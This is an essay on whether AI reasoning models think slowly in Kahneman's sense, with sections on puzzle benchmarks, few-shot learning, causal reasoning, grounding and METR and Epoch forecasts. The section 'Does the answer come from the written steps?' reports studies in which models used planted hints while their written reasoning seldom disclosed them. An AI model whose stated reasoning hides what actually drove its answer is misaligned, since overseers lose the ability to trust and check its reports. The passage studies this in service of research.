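The rise since then is good evidence that models have become more general, though it doesn't show how general they are. A better measure would be a model's score on a new kind of test on the day the test is released, before developers have had time to prepare for it. By that measure, the leading models of March 2026 did very badly. Astra has not yet been tested on a new version of ARC-AGI.

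## Do reasoning models think slowly in Kahneman's sense?

In 2020 Kahneman said deep learning had no System 2. Today's reasoning models can work through 27 × 14 line by line, much as a person would. Whether this is slow thinking in his sense depends on how they produce those lines and whether the answer comes from them.

### Writing as short-term memory

A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through the layers of its network once. If the next token must be the answer to 27 × 14, the model has to find it in that single pass, however hard the sum is. If it writes "27 × 10 = 270" first, it can use that result in every later pass and has less left to work out. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare the growing text to a person's notepad. The text serves as the short-term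 memory that the network lacks.

Ordinary language models could already do some of this when a user asked for step-by-step working. Good written reasoning to train on is scarce and expensive, so developers turned to problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and four reach the right answer. The training program adjusts the network to make attempts like those four more likely and attempts like the other 12 less likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model writes long chains of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, credits the openly released Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this method could match OpenAI's o1.

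The simplest form of this training rewards only the final answer. A chain of reasoning that reaches the right number by luck earns the same reward as a sound proof, so the reward doesn't require the written steps to be the real reasons for the answer.

Researchers disagree about what the training adds. If an ordinary model solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50. Some studies have found that ordinary models catch up with reasoning models when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the training mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach. Shojaee and colleagues found the same on one set of maths problems, but the reasoning models stayed ahead on two newer sets of competition problems. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer problems required more reasoning or whether the models had seen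 fewer of them during training.

### The price of the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05.

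This problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Psychologists use it to see whether people stop to correct the answers System 1 produces. In a paper updated after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 new puzzles of this kind so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data. They gave the puzzles to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to about 450 people, each of whom saw only a few.

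The early models mostly gave confused answers, such as "a lot". The intuitive error became common only as models grew, rising from less than 5 per cent of the early models' answers to 21 per cent for a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and 70 to 90 per cent for the largest versions. A model apparently has to process the puzzle fairly well before it can make the intuitive error. The next generation of models mostly avoided it.

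| Who answered | Right | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to show working | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Telling GPT-3 to use algebra stopped it from giving the obvious answer most of the time, though its algebra was often bad. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working without being told to, which looks like System 2 thinking. Yet ChatGPT-4 still got 88 per cent right when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without working as with it, so the newer models had mostly acquired better intuitions.

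On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, GPT-3 went from 0 to about 78 per cent correct after reading 30 solved examples. Hagendorff and colleagues think the ChatGPT models may have met many similar puzzles in training. Such exposure is a weaker explanation for the models' results on 50 trick questions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, because those questions varied much more. ChatGPT-4 spotted the false assumption in 88 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent for people.

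None of these were reasoning models in today's sense, and the puzzles would be a poor test of the models that followed. Someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before will say "five cents" at once, so a right answer doesn't prove slow thinking. A better test would require so many steps that intuition couldn't supply the whole answer.

### A tower of ten discs

The Tower of Hanoi is such a test. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255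 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues chose this and three other puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. They asked models to list every move, without running any code, and had a simulator check each one. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They also compared Claude with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model it was built on.

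On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest, both kinds of model failed completely, which in the Tower of Hanoi happened at around eight discs. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew harder, but began to write less as they neared the difficulty at which they failed completely, even though they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general problem-solving ability and were bad at exact computation.

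Within days Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments mostly measured something other than reasoning. He credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had six or more pairs and a boat for three. These puzzles are impossible to solve under the rules, but the models still scored zero on them. On the Tower of Hanoi, one model stopped early, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always produced a correct one, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

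The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. They pointed out that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that three pairs can cross in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a ten-disc solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, far below the limit, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before models reached that limit. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. The program for 15 discs is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model can reproduce the method, but not that it could derive or execute it.

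Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Hanoi moves in short stages, so that no single reply was long, and the model still began to fail at about eight discs. On solvable River Crossing puzzles it coped with as many as 100 pairs, but with a four-person boat these need only a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where no such routine works.

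### Bad reasoning or small slips?

A model's scores can collapse suddenly even if it is still reasoning. Suppose it follows the right method but gets each move wrong 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves, which comes to 73 per cent for five discs, 8 per cent for eight and 0.003 per cent for ten. The scores fall this sharply because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, while the model's reliability on each move stays the same.

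*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, as would be expected if small random errors accumulated.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50 per cent. They interpret these as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, arguing that real reasoning would get worse gradually. But their own formula for the chance of success, the same one used above, gives an abrupt drop even for a solver who reasons correctly and sometimes makes a mistake.

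Small slips don't explain all the failures, though. At a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the tower. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve. It also managed only about four valid moves in River Crossing, a puzzle with a far shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If so, the model was relying on familiarity more than a general reasoner should.

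If slips are the main problem, error correction should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million steps into single moves. For each move, their system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a lead of three votes gives the wrong move about once in a million. That is still too often for a million moves, but with a lead of four the whole solution would be correct about 99 times in 100. Their system made no errors and used fairly small models without any special training in reasoning.

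The researchers, not the models, had divided the task into steps, so the result is weak evidence about planning. It does show that the collapse at eight discs did not mark a limit on what machines can carry out. A person who had to recite 1,023 moves from memory would probably make mistakes too, and would do much better with real discs and time to check each move. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show how much the models differed from us.

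### Does the answer come from the written steps?

A person who works out 27 × 14 on paper uses the written steps to reach the answer. A model might reach its answer without using the steps in its chain of thought, even if they read like an explanation.

In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed using the hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 openly available models, whose reasoning was faithful between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Training method affected faithfulness more than model size did. Reasoning models still seem to be more open than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me*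 (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, though it used only one kind of hint.

These experiments show that chains leave things out. The steps in a chain may still matter, since a model can use a hint and its written working together. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the steps or track how the answer changes as the model writes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model favoured each possible answer after every step. The leading answer typically changed for a while and then became fixed, often in a single step. Nothing the model wrote after that changed the answer's probability. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55 per cent and hardly affected its accuracy.

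So a large part of a chain can have little effect on the answer, but the steps before the answer settles may affect it. How much they do seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty shapes the causal role of the steps. This fits the results above, where ChatGPT-4 hardly needed its working to solve the bat-and-ball problem, while Astra did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move.

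Human reasoning is an imperfect standard too. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman described how people often use System 2 to make up reasons for what System 1 has already decided. A model that settles on an answer and then keeps writing arguments for it resembles people in this respect.

### A second system made from the first

Kahneman's main mark of System 2 was effort. Reasoning models spend more tokens on harder problems, at least until the problems become too hard. But people find effort unpleasant, and many get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because they don't bother to check their answer. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested often did the opposite on easy puzzles, finding the right solution early and then continuing to explore wrong ones.

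People have a small capacity for slow thinking, but a model can keep tens of thousands of tokens of working in its context, and its operator can run a thousand copies that don't interfere with one another. However, the model's output becomes less reliable as the text grows longer.

Reasoning models are closer to people in how they check their intuitions. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude typically went through several wrong solutions before it reached the right one. On hard puzzles it often fixed on an early mistake, as people also do, and spent the rest of its tokens there. Reasoning models also describe positions that don't exist yet and work out their consequences. At least in the written text, this is the "if" and "then" reasoning that Kahneman assigned to System 2.

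Hagendorff and colleagues give the best case for calling this System 2. They say the model doesn't choose each word deliberately, but because it rereads what it has written, a series of fast steps adds up to something that resembles slow thought. Other researchers had assumed that the slow system would need separate machinery. In 2021, for example, Nye and colleagues paired a language model with a program that checked its sentences for logical consistency. Reasoning models work without such a program, much as LeCun had expected. This is compatible with Kahneman's definition, since his two systems were never separate parts of the brain.

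The case against the analogy is that it encourages false predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce 100 correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi but could not get three pairs across a river in 11 trips, which a person who could do the first would surely manage. A model's written reasoning may also leave out a hint that determined its answer, whereas a person's notes on a sum usually show how they reached theirs. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves warn that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from human thought, even when the output looks the same.

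Reasoning models can work out answers that they couldn't have produced in a single pass, so deep learning now has something that does the job of System 2. Of the ways it differs from human slow thought, capacity matters most for whether machines will surpass us. A person can follow only one line of slow thought at a time and soon tires, while a model's owner can buy more computation for it to think with. The extra thinking helps only if something catches the mistakes.

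## Can machines learn from few examples, grasp causes and know what words refer to?

Besides reasoning, the abilities Kahneman found missing in machines included learning from a few examples, representing causes, and connecting words with the world. Machines have since made uneven progress on all three, some of it through methods he didn't consider.

### Learning inside a prompt

About four months after Kahneman repeated the point that machines need a million examples, OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A user could put a few solved examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly. The numbers that make up the network don't change when this happens. The network reads the examples along with the question, and its answer depends on both.

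Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a harder test because almost nothing on the web is written in it. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into one prompt for Gemini 1.5. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

That is learning from few examples by any ordinary standard, but the model retains no Kalamang after the conversation ends. It also had to be trained on an enormous amount of other text before it could learn this way.

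### A child's words and a model's words

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives about 100 million by 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by university age. The Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word.

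| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child of 3 | 40 million at most |
| Child of 13 | about 100 million |
| University student | about 350 million |
| DeepSeek-V4 | about 25 trillion |

A child who heard a million words a month, the top of Frank's range, would need about two million years to catch up with the model.

LeCun thinks this comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives a total of roughly 115 trillion bytes. At three bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's training text is about 100 trillion bytes, so the child has taken in about as much data as the model, nearly all of it through the eyes.

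He is right that words are a poor measure of a child's experience. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be the main reason that children learn language from so few words.

### Raising a model on a child's share

Researchers have tested the gap by training models on as little text as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round of a contest to do this, which limited the training text to 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test gives a model two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

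*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model in a contest scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent. An ordinary model in *Reading Without a Reader* needed some 230 billion words to reach about 81 per cent. Better design can therefore greatly reduce the amount of text a model needs, though the contest model also had the advantage of seeing the words on both sides of a gap during training.

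The contest models still fell short on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Children learn this, but small models hardly beat guessing, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. Bazin and colleagues also point out that the contest makes the models look better than they are, because most were trained on the same text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

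Knowledge of the world was harder for a small model to learn than grammar. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what young children in 20 families heard at home. With all the families' transcripts combined, about 2.8 million tokens, a small model got 67 per cent of grammar questions right. On questions about what is plausible in everyday life, it got 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The transcripts were short and left out everything the children saw. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) warns that even a larger set of these recordings, with 4.67 million words, has far fewer words than a child hears in the early years. The result shows how little a model learns from a small amount of speech alone, but not how much it could learn from more.

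### Do children really need only two or three examples?

Older children sometimes do, but toddlers don't. Frank notes that a toddler may hear the word "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. He modelled this change using parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

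*t*^κ

where *t* is the child's age. If κ is 1, each month of listening adds as much as the last. If κ is larger, later months add more.

Suppose a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a word at 20 months, or odds of 1 to 9. By 24 months the child is 1.2 times as old. With κ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 and the chance becomes about 12 per cent. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even the lowest estimate multiplies the odds by nearly 7, raising the chance to about 43 per cent.

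For language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1. Frank suggests that children speed up partly because their memory and processing improve with age, and partly because the words they already know help them work out new ones. His data can't separate these causes, and the language models used a 2019 design. Large models do use what they know to interpret something new in a prompt, as with Kalamang. Frank replies that this skill typically appears only after far more text than any child receives.

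### Learning that lasts

A person who learned Kalamang on Monday would still remember some on Friday, but a released model normally wouldn't retain any of it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers can have a program save notes and add them to later prompts, but this helps only if the program retrieves the right notes.

The alternative is to keep adjusting the network after release. But the same numbers store everything it has learned, so changing them to fit a new fact can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

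In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to study. The model read a passage, wrote notes about what followed from it, and then trained on those notes. The researchers rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions without the passage. Accuracy rose to 47 per cent, from about a third when the model trained on the passage alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, so it couldn't yet accumulate learning as people do over years.

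### Seeing and doing

Suppose a survey of 1,000 families finds that children in homes with many books have larger vocabularies. The survey can't show whether giving a family books would help, because parents who talk to their children a lot may also buy more books.

Imagine 1,000 families, half of them with talkative parents. Of the 500 talkative families, 400 have many books, compared with 100 of the 500 quiet ones. A child has a 70 per cent chance of a large vocabulary if the parents are talkative and a 30 per cent chance if they are quiet, whether or not the family has many books.

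- Homes with many books: (400 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3) / 500 = 62 per cent have a large vocabulary
- Homes with few books: (100 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.3) / 500 = 38 per cent

Anyone who sees books in a home should think it more likely that the child has a large vocabulary. But if a charity gave books to families chosen at random, half would be talkative and half quiet, and 50 per cent of the children would have large vocabularies with or without the gift. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the first probability is P(vocabulary | books) = 0.62 and the second is P(vocabulary | do(books)) = 0.50. Talkative parents are a confounder, a common cause that makes books and large vocabularies go together even though neither affects the other.

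In these terms, Kahneman's complaint was that deep learning can estimate the first number but has no way to represent the second. Although predicting text looks like pure seeing, a model can learn about actions without ever acting, because a lot of text describes what happened when somebody did something, from laboratory reports to complaints about a recipe.

### Recalled causes and new ones

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could pick out the cause in 97 per cent of pairs such as altitude and temperature. A model can answer by recalling that mountains are cold, so the score is only weak evidence that it could work out which of two things causes the other if nobody had written about them.

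*CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested inference more directly. Its yes-or-no questions gave the causal links and the percentages, much like the example of the books, and some used invented words so that common knowledge would not help. GPT-4 got 62 per cent of the questions right, or 70 per cent when the prompt led it through the steps.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues told seventeen language models only which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than chance. Extra training on such problems raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, apparently because the trained models had learned the wording of the problems more than the method for solving them.

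These models came before reasoning models, which can do the few lines of arithmetic in an example like the one above. The harder part of causal thinking comes before the arithmetic, when someone has to suspect that talkative parents might matter or decide which experiment would settle the question.

The ARC-AGI-3 games test some of these abilities. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions on most levels, so it must have chosen informative experiments and drawn the right conclusions from them. That is strong evidence against the view that such systems can only match patterns passively. But chance plays no part in the games, so a player can learn what a button does by pressing it once. A doctor who sees a patient recover after taking a drug doesn't know whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Success at the games doesn't show that a model would handle that problem well.

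### What text reveals about colour, touch and movement

A dictionary defines words using other words. Someone who knew no English could follow its definitions for ever without learning that "red" has anything to do with how tomatoes look. This is the grounding problem behind Kahneman's complaint about translation programs.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much the visitors could work out from it about what those beings saw and heard.

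Researchers asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours were, then used the ratings to place similar colours close together on a map, which produced the familiar colour wheel. Ratings of musical notes produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie near each other, as they do for Western listeners. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of .89 with people's for colours and .92 for pitch, but the best figures for taste and for the sound of different instruments were only .54 and .42. The colour result is less surprising because the prompts named each colour by a code giving its amounts of red, green and blue, from which a model could have calculated part of the answer.

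Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with everyday words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, they compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. Some ratings were for emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine, and others were for how much people experience it by smell or with their legs, for example. The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another.

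| Kind of question | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of imagining and similar | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

Models may do worst on movement because people rarely describe it. Recipe writers tell readers to crack an egg but not how hard to grip it. But ratings measure what a model has learned about human experience, which isn't quite the same as knowing what words refer to. A person who had never smelled a rose could score well by remembering what others say about roses.

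Later experiments show that a model may have this knowledge without using it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to list what an abstract word such as "art" brings to mind, the models mentioned feelings less often than people did and gave more word associations. Across the words, the kinds of things a model listed correlated with the kinds people listed at .37 at most, while two groups of people would correlate at above .9. Yet when asked directly how strongly words relate to colour, emotion, movement and so on, the best model reached .76, against about .89 for people.

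Training can also add some of what is missing without giving a model senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of sensory words. The agreement between its map of the words and the human one rose from .19 to .72, and much of the gain carried over between English and Dutch. Training on similar information written as questions and answers helped much less. The model had evidently learned to give human-like ratings, which is useful but falls short of the contact with the world that Kahneman had in mind.

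### What pictures add

Kahneman conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a completely paralysed person could still learn a great deal. By that standard, a model that takes in pictures as well as text has begun to learn what words refer to.

It is hard to tell just by comparing existing models whether training on images improves their grasp of words. In an early version of the Xu study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual each word is correlated at .27 with people's ratings, against .76 for GPT-4, which had trained on images. The later version found that GPT-4 improved most on features closely tied to vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found that it had improved about as much on pitch as on colour. They suspected that better training on text was responsible.

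Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, came closer to an experiment by comparing text models with versions that developers had extended to handle images. They asked questions in words only, such as whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. Learning from images raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent, while people scored 86. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap has probably narrowed.

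Pictures matter more when the model can look at one while it answers. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), researchers showed leading models 15 coloured caps and asked them to arrange the caps by hue, a standard test for colour blindness. The models arranged them as a person with normal vision would. When told to answer as a colour-blind person, they reproduced only part of the right pattern, and often gave a green-blind person's order when asked for a red-blind person's. When the researchers instead changed the colours to those a colour-blind person sees, the models produced the right pattern in 54 to 59 of 60 trials.

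The models could connect colours with an instruction about hue, the link between words and perception that Kahneman asked for. They did much worse when they had to get the same result from a description.

### LeCun's objection

LeCun thinks that adding pictures to a language model won't be enough. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the present situation and a possible action. An agent with such a model can test plans before it acts. Language models learn to predict words, and LeCun argues that words contain too little information about the physical world for this training to produce a world model.

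The rival view is that predicting words well may force a network to build a model of whatever the words describe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. They trained a small network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then tell from the network's internal activity which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. The network was therefore using its internal board to predict moves.

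A network can also predict well with a bad model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. Both networks were small and learned one narrow task, so they show what can happen inside a language model but not what usually happens. LeCun is wrong if he means that predicting sequences can't produce a world model, but the taxi experiment supports his worry about relying on a model learned that way.

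LeCun's own approach starts from video. A program that predicts every detail of the next frame wastes computation on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. His design turns the video into an abstract summary and predicts only the missing parts. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To act, the system compares a picture of the present scene with a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal. It then repeats the process with a new picture of the scene.

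In two laboratories where it had never trained, the system picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object. Sixty-two hours is very little practice, so this is good evidence that watching can prepare a machine to learn quickly from doing. But the researchers helped by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps, and the results depended on where they put the camera. Robots controlled by models developed from language models can do similar chores, so the experiment shows that LeCun's method works on simple tasks but doesn't rule out the language-model approach.

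### Which abilities have machines gained?

Models can learn from a few examples within a prompt, sometimes as well as a person with the same materials, so the objection Kahneman borrowed from Marcus no longer holds in its original form. But released models do not yet learn lastingly from so few examples, and no one has trained a model to adult competence on only as many words as a child encounters.

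Models have also partly acquired a grasp of causes. They recall causal facts very well, and the best can discover how an unfamiliar game works by experimenting with it. The evidence that they can work out what an action does is much weaker when chance and hidden causes obscure its effect.

Current models can partly connect words to what they refer to, and do this much better for vision than for the other senses. They can apply colour words to colours they are shown, which meets Kahneman's minimal requirement for those words. Their information about smell, taste and the feel of movement still comes mostly from what people have written.

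## Is human-level machine thought near?

Machines have gained part of what Kahneman found missing, and forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. Much of their argument concerns a chart by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. The chart plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, which rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT to at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If this length keeps doubling every few months, models will soon complete projects that take people months. Some forecasters conclude from this trend that human-level AI is only a few years away.

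### Timing tasks on people

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, regardless of how long the machine takes. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

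Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

log-odds of success = *s* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 when the chance of success is 50 per cent. The time a person takes to do the task is *t*, and *s* is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

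Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and *s* is 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the model has a 23 per cent chance. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The 4 hours must therefore be halved 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, which gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 48 minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for the first five models in the table. METR added the sixth in May 2026.

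| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Most later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

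A four-month doubling time leads to much longer tasks than a seven-month one. If the starting point is 16 hours, doubling every four months gives 16 × 2³ = 128 hours after a year, or about three working weeks, while doubling every seven months gives 16 × 2^(12/7), or about 52 hours. After two years, the four-month rate gives 1,024 hours, roughly half a working year, and the seven-month rate gives 172 hours, roughly a working month.

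There is a plausible reason to expect the slower pace. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of developers' computing budgets. Developers could increase that share quickly while it was small, but they can't keep doing so once it is already large.

### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI tracks progress differently, by combining the scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score is

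1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 170. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent on the easier one and 12 per cent on the harder. A model that scores 50 per cent on the harder one has a capability of 170, even if nobody has tried it on the easier one. The index can therefore compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks, and it can still be used after the best models have mastered the older ones.

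The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the recent growth at about 14 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that growth had almost doubled after April 2024. An April 2026 report, listed in Epoch's *Our latest work*, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

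In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index has accompanied one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This agrees well with the direct estimates but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from the same models.

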